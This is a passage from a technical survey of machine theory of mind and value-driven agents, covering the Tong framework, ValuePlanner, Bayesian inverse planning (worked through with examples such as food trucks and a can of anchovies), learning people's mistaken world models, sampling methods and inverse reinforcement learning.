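An agent's life is then a path through this space as its architecture, skills and values change. He and colleagues define AGI as the interplay of these components, and call an agent that has reached human level in all three a "Tong Agent", after the Chinese word for "general".

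They illustrate how the components work together with a hungry agent in a kitchen:

1. A value selector, V_select(V; θ_agent), chooses the dimensions that matter now, such as sustenance. The parameters θ_agent describe the individual agent, so a diligent one might put work before comfort.
2. A skill selector, U_select(U, V_select, x; θ), chooses skills that suit those values and the scene, x. The agent might need to recognise food, read a recipe and move its arms.
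3. The agent uses these skills to build a "parse graph" of the scene. Its nodes are things such as a pot and a stove, and its edges are relations, such as that the pot is on the stove.
4. It generates further graphs of future scenes that would increase the selected values, such as one in which a meal is ready. The step from the present graph to a future one defines a task.
5. It learns a policy for completing the task, using the standard reinforcement-learning objective of maximising total reward, with later rewards discounted.

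The results then change the agent's skills and selectors. Its values can also expand from individual needs (V0) to concerns about other individuals, such as reputation and responsibility (V+), and then to concerns about society, such as the rule of law (V++).

In this framework, "value" mostly means what motivates the agent itself. The framework has a dedicated structure for these values but does not specify one for understanding other people's. He and colleagues say that C includes theory of mind, but none of the modules they define for C is dedicated to representing other minds. They list predicting other people's intentions and emotions among the more advanced social skills, which belong to U.

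He and colleagues give two reasons for a separate value component. One is that an agent needs something to drive it to choose tasks and learn new skills. The other is that models like ChatGPT learn from conversations among people whose values often conflict, so the models' answers can express conflicting or socially unacceptable values. He and colleagues think developers should prevent this by defining values and principles in advance.

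That is a reason to choose a system's values deliberately, but developers could try to do so through training, without building a separate part. A separate part would not resolve the conflicts either, because somebody still has to decide which values go into it. Defining those values in advance is also hard to reconcile with the idea that V expands through experience. Even if an agent starts with good values, there needs to be some assurance that the ones it adds later will be good too.

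The mathematics doesn't provide this assurance. He and colleagues describe an agent's development with the equation d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t), where the function Evo determines how the three components change. They prove results for particular kinds of function. For example, a linear system with a symmetric matrix settles down if all the matrix's eigenvalues are negative. Taken literally, this means that every number describing the agent shrinks to zero, so the numbers would have to measure distance from some mature state that the theory doesn't specify. The proofs concern differential equations in general, and researchers could use them to draw conclusions about minds only if they knew the function Evo for a real agent.

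He and colleagues also define "cognitive completeness". A system has it if, for any way a person could reasonably understand a scene, some setting of the system's parameters would produce the same parse graph. This doesn't guarantee that any training method would find that setting. The paper reports no experiments.

### The Tong test and TongTong

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, proposes a way to measure agents of this kind. The test takes place in virtual 3D environments that can generate an unlimited number of tasks. Peng and colleagues define a task by its possible starting states and the states that count as completing it. These states can be physical, such as where an object is, or social, such as where an agent believes the object is, so the environments could include false-belief tests.

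The test covers five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels. Values also have five levels, from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision and values, and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. An agent's result is six numbers: the highest level it reaches in each ability, and one number for values.

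To test an agent's values, evaluators put it in a scene without giving it a task. If the agent moves a cup that is dangerously close to the edge of a table, that is some evidence that it values safety. But it might equally have learned to put cups in the middle of tables, or it might care about protecting the cup rather than people. Evaluators would need many varied scenes to tell these explanations apart.

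Peng and colleagues argue that if a machine's values and its model of human values use the same dimensions, it can learn what people prefer from limited interaction. This is plausible, since a machine that already had a dimension for comfort would only need to learn how much comfort mattered to Ben. But the machine would have two sets of weights, its own and its estimate of Ben's, and learning the second would not automatically change the first. Peng and colleagues also say that separate systems should constrain what a value-driven AGI does, so their proposal doesn't rely on its values alone.

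The group's agent is TongTong, a digital little girl who learns in simulated environments and whose goals and plans arise from her value system. ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk about this work, puts her intelligence on the Tong test at the level of a 3- to 4-year-old child but gives no scores. Even if the comparison is right, it doesn't show whether TongTong understands false beliefs, because children of that age did poorly in Wimmer and Perner's study.

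### ValuePlanner

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports quantitative results for a related design. Its agent, ValuePlanner, lives alone in a simulated home without instructions, so it has to decide what to do.

Its values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to the home. They left out power, tradition and universalism, and divided security into the agent's physical security and that of its surroundings. Since nobody else was at home, they merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", which means looking after the environment. They replaced self-direction with "enrichment", the satisfaction of doing everyday things well, and kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement. The resulting seven values no longer include caring about another person.

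Each agent has a "persona", a list of weights, w, that gives the importance of each value. If an action at time t changes the seven values by the amounts in a list ΔV_t, the total gain over a sequence of actions is:

Σ_t w · ΔV_t

Suppose an agent gives hedonism a weight of 0.8 and stewardship a weight of 0.2. Playing a game that adds 3 to hedonism is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and cleaning the kitchen, which adds 5 to stewardship, is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the agent plays the game. If the weights were swapped, it would clean the kitchen.

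ValuePlanner separates choosing goals from planning how to achieve them. A language model proposes a list of goals. A critic, also a language model, checks whether other goals would produce more value, and the first model revises the list. A conventional planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves each goal. If it finds that none exists, the language model must correct the goal. After each success, the model also looks for ways to combine the remaining goals.

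Zhang and colleagues tested it with five personas, each with two starting conditions, such as rested and full or exhausted and hungry. They compared it with four other methods that use language models, and gave every method the same descriptions of the seven values. ReAct decides step by step, Plan-and-Solve makes a complete plan first, Reflexion revises its behaviour after written feedback, and D2A acts on simulated desires.

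| Method | Value gain | Match with persona | Kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner gained considerably more value than the others and did a wider variety of things. But a language model scored the gains, and ValuePlanner's critic was also a language model working towards the same objective, so the scores may partly reflect what such models tend to rate highly in a plan. This is less of a concern because Zhang and colleagues had 13 people compare pairs of action sequences, and the people's judgements correlated strongly with the model's scores.

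The third column matters more for judging the value system. A language model inferred each agent's ranking of the seven values from the agent's actions, and the score shows how closely this ranking matched the agent's actual persona, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. ValuePlanner scored no better than ReAct, the simplest method, so its design did not make its behaviour reflect its values more faithfully.

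Most of the improvement in value gain seems to come from the critic. Without it, ValuePlanner scored 12.42, only slightly above D2A. Two rounds of criticism raised this to 14.61 and four rounds to 17.08. When Zhang and colleagues removed the adjustments after each goal, the score was higher, at 18.30, but the share of actions that failed rose from 2.97% to 5.13%. The smaller of these differences may mean little, because there were only ten scenarios, with large variation between them. The experiments suggest that repeatedly checking plans against stated values helps an agent pursue those values, whether or not it has a separate part for them.

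### Does the human brain have a special system?

If the human brain had a special system for theory of mind, engineers would have some reason to build a similar one. Cuzzolin says it is still under debate whether the brain has such a system. A review he calls rather outdated found a network of regions that become active when people reason about minds. The network's core included parts of the prefrontal cortex and the superior temporal sulcus, while other regions took part depending on relatively minor features of the task. More recent research on how people understand indirect remarks found that activity varies even in regions researchers usually associate with theory of mind.

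A brain region that is active whenever people think about false beliefs may not be specialised for thinking about minds. It might do something more general, such as keeping two versions of a scene apart. To show specialisation, researchers would need evidence that the region contributes little to tasks that require the same general skills but don't involve thinking about minds.

Mirror neurons respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, so they once seemed a promising basis for simulation. But Cuzzolin reports that in brain stimulation experiments, mirror neuron areas helped people distinguish one type of grip from another but didn't seem to help them interpret why someone was gripping something.

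Cuzzolin thinks the evidence favours the view that the brain assembles theory of mind from basic building blocks rather than having a single innate module for it. This is one reason he recommends reusable modules for machines. But even clear evidence of specialisation in adult brains wouldn't show that designers need to build it into machines, because the specialisation could come from learning.

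### Innate social drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks the brain's important built-in social structure concerns what people want. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out random and learns during a person's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific circuits that genes lay down. Its innate drives work roughly like the reward function in reinforcement learning. They make pain feel bad and eating when hungry feel good.

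According to Byrnes, some of these drives are social and give rise to compassion, friendship, spite, a sense of justice and the wish to follow norms. On this view, people learn to understand each other with much the same machinery they use to learn about everything else, but they care about each other because of separate, innate circuits.

This raises what Byrnes calls a symbol-grounding problem. If the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity will mean "my friend is upset". The Steering Subsystem therefore needs some other way to detect the situations that should trigger compassion. Byrnes sketches how this could work, and an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, presents its examples as illustrations of the kind of algorithm to look for.

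In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes predicts that someone will eventually rebuild or reinvent the learning algorithm of the human cortex. Under his theory, such a machine could learn to understand people extremely well, but it would have no reason to be kind to them without something like human social drives. Byrnes considers it plausible that general intelligence requires some innate drives, such as curiosity, but he does not count kindness towards friends among them. If he is right, a machine could be generally intelligent and model people without acting on human values.

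Copying human drives might help, but they include spite as well as compassion, so developers would have to choose which ones to copy and understand how they work. Byrnes spent 2025 trying to apply his account to AI alignment and found that work much harder than the neuroscience.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly proposes that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions, or measures of error, which train different parts of the cortex. It draws on Byrnes's work, so it is only partly independent support. Byrnes's prediction also concerns a learning algorithm that he considers different from that of large language models, which learn from text written by people who already have social drives.

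### Built-in structure and general learning

The main objection to many of these designs is Sutton's bitter lesson, that general methods with more computation eventually outperform methods that rely on built-in knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods a system can use to discover such knowledge for itself.

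This objection is strongest against designs in which people write the contents of a mind, such as a BDI agent's plans and rules. ValuePlanner has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its planner uses a fixed set of rules about the household, so it can't discover that a bowl would also serve as a lid. Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly argued that writing models of other minds by hand would become less practical as the agents and their tasks grew more complex. GPT-5 has since received full marks for theory of mind in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, which suggests that general training has made much progress without such models.

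One reply is that structure reduces the amount of data a system needs, as in the example of 20 aims and 20 beliefs. The ICLR abstract contrasts systems that use "large data for small tasks" with the value-driven approach behind TongTong, which aims to use small data for large tasks. This matters most for machines that have little data to learn from, such as a robot that has to learn about one family from a few weeks in their home.

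A system's structure can also make it more reliable. ValuePlanner's planning program rejects any goal it can prove unreachable, whereas a language model alone might attempt it. The proof is only as accurate as the rules describing the household, but given those rules, it holds regardless of how much training the language model has had.

He and colleagues offer a different defence. They argue that researchers need concepts such as skills and values to make sense of intelligence, just as programmers use high-level languages rather than basic machine instructions and doctors don't treat patients by starting from carbon and hydrogen atoms. This is a good reason to describe a machine in those terms, but engineers don't necessarily have to build it from corresponding parts. ToMnet's predictions, for example, reflected what agents could and couldn't have seen, although nobody had written a rule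 about seeing.

Sutton's argument has less force against building in values. With more computation, a system can learn how to win at chess, but somebody must first decide that it should try to win. Byrnes's theory similarly separates a general learner from the source of its reward. Even developers who use general methods therefore have to choose what to reward. But they may need the reward only during training, in which case the finished system wouldn't need a separate part for values.

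## Inferring what a person believes and wants from what they do

Inverse planning uses the can Ben takes to calculate what he probably believes and wants. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand each other's actions, and *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended it to infer beliefs and desires together. Such models are usually called Bayesian theory of mind, which Cuzzolin describes as the mainstream approach to uncertainty in the field.

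These models clearly have a dedicated structure. Their designers decide in advance that one set of variables will represent beliefs, another will represent desires, and a planner will combine the two.

### The calculation

Inverse planning has three steps:

1. List the possible combinations of beliefs, b, and desires, d, and give each a prior probability, P(b, d). This is how likely the combination seems before the person does anything.
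2. For each combination, use a planner to work out how likely a person with those beliefs and desires would be to take the action, a. This is the likelihood, P(a | b, d).
3. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the sum of all these products so that the results add up to 1.

The third step is Bayes' rule:

P(b, d | a) = P(a | b, d) × P(b, d) / Σ P(a | b′, d′) × P(b′, d′)

The denominator sums over every combination on the list. The result, P(b, d | a), is the posterior, or how likely each combination is given the action the person took. When the person acts again, the posterior becomes the new prior.

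The prior can contain information about what an agent is likely to want. For example, the prior in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives a higher probability to the agent wanting an object that is close to it.

Suppose Ben is looking at a can of anchovies. An observer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that he wants anchovies and a 0.8 probability that he wants tuna. Whichever he wants, there is a 0.1 probability that he misreads the label and mistakes one fish for the other. He takes the can with probability 0.9 if he thinks it holds what he wants, and with probability 0.05 if he doesn't. The observer sees him take it.

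| Ben wants | The label | Prior | Chance he takes the can | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovies | He reads it correctly | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.60 |
| Anchovies | He misreads it | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Tuna | He reads it correctly | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.13 |
| Tuna | He misreads it | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.27 |

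The products add up to 0.271. The first two rows cover the cases where Ben wants anchovies, so the probability that he wants them is (0.162 + 0.001) / 0.271, or about 0.60.

A model that assumes he read the label correctly compares only two cases, with products of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for anchovies and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for tuna. The probability that he wants anchovies is then 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82. Most methods that recover only a reward function make a similar assumption. A household machine that used this model to order a dozen more cans would greatly overestimate the probability that he wants anchovies.

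The observer can also use the full calculation to infer what Ben believed. The probability that he misread the label rises from 0.1 to 0.27, because a mistake would explain why someone who probably likes tuna took anchovies. If the observer then learns that Ben does want tuna, only the last two rows remain, and the probability of a mistake rises to 0.072 / 0.108, or about 0.67.

### Boltzmann rationality

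The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 were simply given. In most models they come from a formula that makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | b, d) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′))

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, given their beliefs and desires. The sum covers all available actions. A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same rule with a plan's cost in place of its reward, which adds a minus sign.

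The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows β to be zero or any positive number. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person becomes almost certain to choose the best action.

In the earlier example, Ben expected a reward of 9.6 from one can and 2.4 from the other. If those are his only options, he takes the better can 67% of the time when β is 0.1, 97% of the time when it is 0.5, and 99.9% of the time when it is 1. For a given β, these percentages depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to both would not change them.

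These percentages also depend on the scale of the rewards. With rewards of 96 and 24, a β of 0.05 would give the same 97%. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that choices determine only the product of β and the reward scale, so a value of β is meaningful only for a given scale.

An observer's choice of β determines how much it learns from each action. If Ben is choosing between taking the can and leaving it, halving β changes the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 to 0.75 and 0.19. The posterior for anchovies then falls from 0.60 to 0.42, because his choice could more easily have been careless. Doubling β instead raises the posterior to 0.69. If β is zero, the observer learns nothing and the posterior stays at 0.2. Raising β further can't push the posterior above about 0.69, since a perfectly careful Ben who has misread the label will also take the can.

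*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* defends the formula as the only consistent one under certain assumptions, including that the relative probability of choosing one option over another doesn't depend on what else is available. This assumption fails when some options are near-duplicates. If Ben likes tuna and anchovies equally and sees one can of each, the formula gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second, identical can of tuna raises the predicted probability that he buys tuna to two thirds, though he has no new reason to want it.

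The formula also treats every departure from the best action as noise. The NIPE paper acknowledges that it accounts only for non-systematic mistakes, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* adds that it doesn't model learning or exploration. Someone may deliberately try anchovies, for example, to find out whether they like them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls Boltzmann rationality the standard model of human decision-making, and notes that researchers usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noise in people's choices.

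### The food-truck experiments

In 2017, Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements about minds resemble this calculation. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, share two parking spots, so at least one is always absent. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

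People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. They inferred that he wanted Mexican food even though the Mexican truck was nowhere in the scene.

The model reaches the same conclusion because every step costs the student a little. Walking past the Korean truck makes sense only if he hopes for something better, and turning back makes sense only if he didn't find it. To follow this reasoning, the model has to keep track of what he sees on the way:

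P(b₀, b₁, d, v, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | v, b₀) × P(v | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". From right to left, the terms are the prior over his initial beliefs b₀, his desires d and the situation s; the probability that he has view v in that situation; the probability that this view changes his beliefs to b₁; and the probability that he then takes action a. Baker and colleagues use "desires" to mean preferences expressed as numbers, one for each truck.

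In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of 73 scenarios, which differed in the layout, the trucks present, the student's starting point and his path. They rated on seven-point scales how much he liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

The second experiment reversed the problem by asking 176 participants to infer where the three food carts were from a person's path. Participants couldn't see the carts, but they knew that the person preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. For each of 19 paths, they judged how likely each of the six possible arrangements of carts was.

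Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones:

- TrueBelief assumed that the person always knew where everything was.
- NoCost assumed that walking cost nothing.
- MotionHeuristic ignored mental states and predicted ratings from cues such as movement towards a truck.

The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements in scenarios that Baker and colleagues had not used to fit the model. A correlation of 1 would be perfect.

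| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

As expected, TrueBelief couldn't predict judgements about beliefs, but it also predicted judgements about desires less well than the full model. This supports the view that people infer beliefs and desires together. The student's desire for Mexican food is hard to explain without his mistaken hope of finding it.

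MotionHeuristic is a stronger alternative, since it did as well as the full model on beliefs. However, its predictions mostly fell into two clusters and did not capture the variation within each. It also needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, whereas the full model applied the same principles to both.

The 0.91 result for desires is less impressive than it looks. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the nearest truck, and people's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with those ratings. Its success with desires therefore comes from predicting the differences between the seven types. People's judgements about beliefs varied more within types, and the model predicted some of that variation.

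The experiments also measured agreement with onlookers rather than accuracy. The student was a triangle on a screen, so he had no real desires to compare their judgements with. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others are rational even when they don't plan well. A machine that copied people's judgements perfectly would also copy this mistake.

### Learning a person's mistaken model of the world

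Both the student and Ben were wrong about where something was. People can also be wrong about what their actions will do, as when a driver brakes too late on ice. An observer who assumes that the driver understands how cars brake on ice might conclude that she wanted to skid.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to learn such mistaken models from behaviour. They assume that a person's actions are nearly the best ones according to the person's own idea of how the world works, even if they are poor ones in reality. The method has four steps:

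1. Record the person doing several tasks whose goals the machine already knows.
2. Propose a model, T, of what the person thinks each action will lead to.
3. Work out how good each action would seem to someone who believed T, and use the Boltzmann formula to calculate how likely that person would be to take the recorded actions.
4. Adjust T until the recorded actions are as likely as possible.

The third step uses a version of the Bellman equation, a standard equation in reinforcement learning:

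Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the states s′ that might follow if the person takes action a in state s. R is the reward for that step, V is the value of the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. R is known because the goal is known, and the machine can observe the person's actions, so T is the main thing left to find.

The goals must be known because a false belief and an unusual goal can explain the same behaviour, as they could with Ben. If a friend sends Ben out for tuna and he comes back with anchovies, the probability that he misread the label is about 0.67, using the same numbers as before. If he does it again, and any confusion about the label would persist between trips, the probability rises to 0.97. The friend can then better interpret what Ben buys for himself.

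If a person always pursues the same known goal, the machine could explain everything they do by supposing they think every action leads to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several goals and required a single model of the world to explain the person's actions across all of them. In some experiments, they also assumed that the person expected only outcomes that some action could really produce.

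The first test of the method used simulated users in a grid of 49 squares. These users were mistaken about the controls, so pressing "left" might move them down. A standard method that assumed they understood the controls failed to learn their rewards. One that tried to learn their rewards and mistaken beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than the method that learned the beliefs first.

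Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine known goals. Players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The model that best explained their actions was a slower version of the real game.

The researchers used this model to help players. Whenever a player pressed a button, the system inferred what the player expected to happen and took the action that would come closest to achieving it in the real game. Players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

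This shows that the learned model was useful, but not that it described what players believed. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know how a system works but still plan with a simplified version because the full one is too hard to think through. The mistakes were also simple. The models in the continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable numbers, and Reddy and colleagues say that models with more would require better ways of ruling out false explanations.

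### Why the calculation becomes expensive

Ben's case needed only four combinations, but the number grows quickly. If a person can be right or wrong about each of K facts, there are 2ᴷ possible sets of beliefs, which is 64 for six facts, 32,768 for fifteen and over a billion for thirty.

An observer has even more possibilities to consider when beliefs come in degrees. Suppose the observer considers every way of dividing a person's confidence among possible worlds in steps of 10%. With three possible worlds, such as the three things the student might expect in the far parking spot, there are 66 possible beliefs. With the 24 worlds of the second food-truck experiment, there are more than 92 million.

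The observer then has to predict what a person with each combination of beliefs and desires would do, which means solving a planning problem for each combination. Baker and colleagues note that planning under uncertainty is intractable in general. Their scenes were small enough for approximate solvers, but they warned that considering every combination at once could become impractical in more complex settings.

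The number of cases multiplies again when the observer considers beliefs about other people's beliefs. If there are ten possibilities for what Ben believes and ten for what he thinks the cashier believes, the observer has 100 combinations to consider. Adding ten possibilities for what Ben thinks the cashier thinks Ben believes makes 1,000.

Faster hardware helps up to a point. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) models six beliefs of people deciding whether to evacuate from a wildfire, and reports that a graphics processor could still consider every combination efficiently with fifteen. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* describes memo, a programming language that runs such models on the same kind of hardware, in some cases 3,000 times faster or more. But each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the work, so a 3,000-fold speedup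 makes room for only about eleven more.

Another option is to simplify the beliefs. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), which combines inverse planning with language models, represents a person's belief about each object's location separately. Five objects that could each be in any of ten places have 100,000 possible arrangements, but this method needs only 50 probabilities. It therefore can't represent connections between objects' locations, such as the student's knowledge that if the Lebanese truck is in the far spot, the Mexican truck isn't.

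### Sampling and limited planning

Many recent systems track only a sample of the possible explanations of a person's actions. They build on *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which combined sampling with a planner that needs less computation.

The method starts with a set of guesses, called particles, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each observed action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the method draws a new set from the current guesses in proportion to their weights, so unlikely guesses tend to disappear. It can also propose new goals that fit the latest observations, which allows a discarded goal to return.

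The planner searches only a limited number of possibilities, acts on the most promising partial plan and then plans again. The observer therefore doesn't need a complete plan for every goal in advance. Limited planning also explains some human mistakes better than Boltzmann rationality does. In one maze, for example, someone who wants a blue gem uses their only key to get closer to it, without noticing that they will need two keys later. The observer can still infer that the person wanted the blue gem, even though it is now out of reach.

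Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with one that calculated a Boltzmann-rational policy for each goal. In the maze, which had about 100,000 states, their method took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, while the Boltzmann method took 154. Three quarters of the way along each path, their method ranked the right goal first 74% of the time, while the Boltzmann method did no better than a random guess among three goals. In a much smaller problem with 125 states, the Boltzmann method was faster and, at the same point in the path, more accurate. Sampling is useful mainly when the full calculation is too large to finish.

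One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' tests involved identifying which of 20 kinds of attack a hacker was planning against a set of servers. An observer would want to know this to stop the hacker rather than to help. They also warned that governments could use mature versions of the technology for surveillance.

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes the sampling cheaper or applies it to harder questions:

- *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) samples only the person's intention. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard formula for tracking moving objects, to estimate their position, so it needs less computation for each guess.
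- *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers how limited a person's memory is from what they do. It places one particle filter inside another and works out in advance how people with different limits would act.
- *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) considers goals in the form of short computer programs, which can describe subgoals and the order of steps, instead of choosing from a fixed list. It tests each one with a robot planner that has limited computing power.
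- *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) stores plans for reuse and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below 0.1.

Dropping unlikely hypotheses can make an observer misjudge what a person wants. If an observer had applied the same threshold to Ben's four combinations before he acted, it would have discarded the one in which he wants tuna and misreads the label, because its prior was 0.08. It would then have concluded that he wanted anchovies with probability 0.82, as if it had never considered that he might misread the label. A false belief often looks unlikely until someone acts on it, so an observer needs a way to restore discarded hypotheses.

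### Minds that model other minds

Nested beliefs also make such models hard to write. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, point out that a single Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables influence each other, has a fixed size, so a network for what Alice believes can't also represent what Alice thinks Bob wants. In the programming language memo, researchers can combine words such as "knows", "thinks" and "wants" to describe any number of people and levels. The language also catches the common error of letting one simulated person read another's mind.

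Chandra and colleagues propose that an adult's theory of mind is something like memo, a small, specialised language for building models of particular situations. On this view, knowledge such as the rules of tic-tac-toe lies outside the language. If they are right, people have a dedicated structure for understanding minds.

Deep nesting takes a lot of computation even in a convenient language, so other researchers approximate. *AutoToM* (2025), which also uses language models, samples a single possible state at each level. If Ann thinks the chocolate is probably in the cupboard but might be in a drawer, the system picks one of these and uses it to work out what Ann thinks Maxi believes. The computation then grows slowly with each level, but a single sample doesn't show how unsure Ann is.

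*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) deals with people who are unsure how deeply others reason about them. Finding the best response can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. The framework approximates it with a method called QMDP, which calculates how good each action would be if the person knew the others' depth of reasoning, then averages the results across depths, weighted by how likely each depth is. This requires solving only one ordinary planning problem for each depth.

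A well-known weakness of QMDP is that it plans as though all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so it assigns no value to gathering information. Baker and colleagues imagined a window in the building through which the student could check the far parking spot without walking all the way round. Their model predicts that he would sometimes go to the window first. Under QMDP's assumption he would learn the answer anyway, so an observer who used QMDP to model his planning would struggle to explain why he went there.

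## Recovering a reward function by inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually makes inverse planning much simpler by assuming that a person's beliefs are correct and inferring only what the person wants. It would be wrong about Ben, but it can handle problems far too large for a calculation over every possible belief. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces IRL to the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, who proposed the problem in 1964 as inverse optimal control.

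### The problem

The observer starts with:

- the states a person can be in and the actions they can take
- the transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the discount factor, γ, which is between 0 and 1
- demonstrations, which are records of the states the person passed through and the actions they took.

The task is to find a reward function, R, under which no other behaviour would earn much more total reward than the demonstrated behaviour. Researchers call the person who demonstrates it "the expert", even when the behaviour takes little skill, such as choosing a way home.

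A machine could also copy the expert without inferring what the expert wants. In behaviour cloning, it learns to predict the expert's action in each state and then takes that action. Small errors lead it into states the expert was never in. If a cloned driver drifts towards the kerb, for instance, it has no example of how to get back. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the standard result that if the copy has an error rate of ε on the expert's own states, its expected mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't lead to further errors.

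A machine that has the reward function can plan its way out of states the expert never visited. A reward function is also a shorter description of the expert's behavior, because someone who wants tuna has to take a different path through every supermarket, while the reward for tuna stays the same.

A machine can use the reward function it infers without adopting it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention poker programs, which could play better against people by learning how much their opponents care about money or favour certain hands.

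### An optimal demonstrator

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function that could explain a given policy, on the assumption that the policy is optimal. R qualifies if, for every alternative action a:

(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P\* is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other when the expert acts, and P_a is the corresponding table for the alternative action. I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP\*)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, in the reinforcement-learning sense. The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the expert's action leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as the alternative would.

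Suppose someone can spend each day at home or in a café, always chooses the café, and γ is 0.9. The value of being in the café is 10 times its daily reward, r_café. The value of being at home is r_home + 9 × r_café, because the person goes to the café the next day. The condition reduces to r_café ≥ r_home. Rewards of 5 for the café and 2 for home satisfy it, as do 100 and 2, and 0 and 0.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that qualify. Theirs prefers rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, with a penalty, λ, on large rewards:

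maximise Σ_s min_a [(P\*(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP\*)⁻¹R] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

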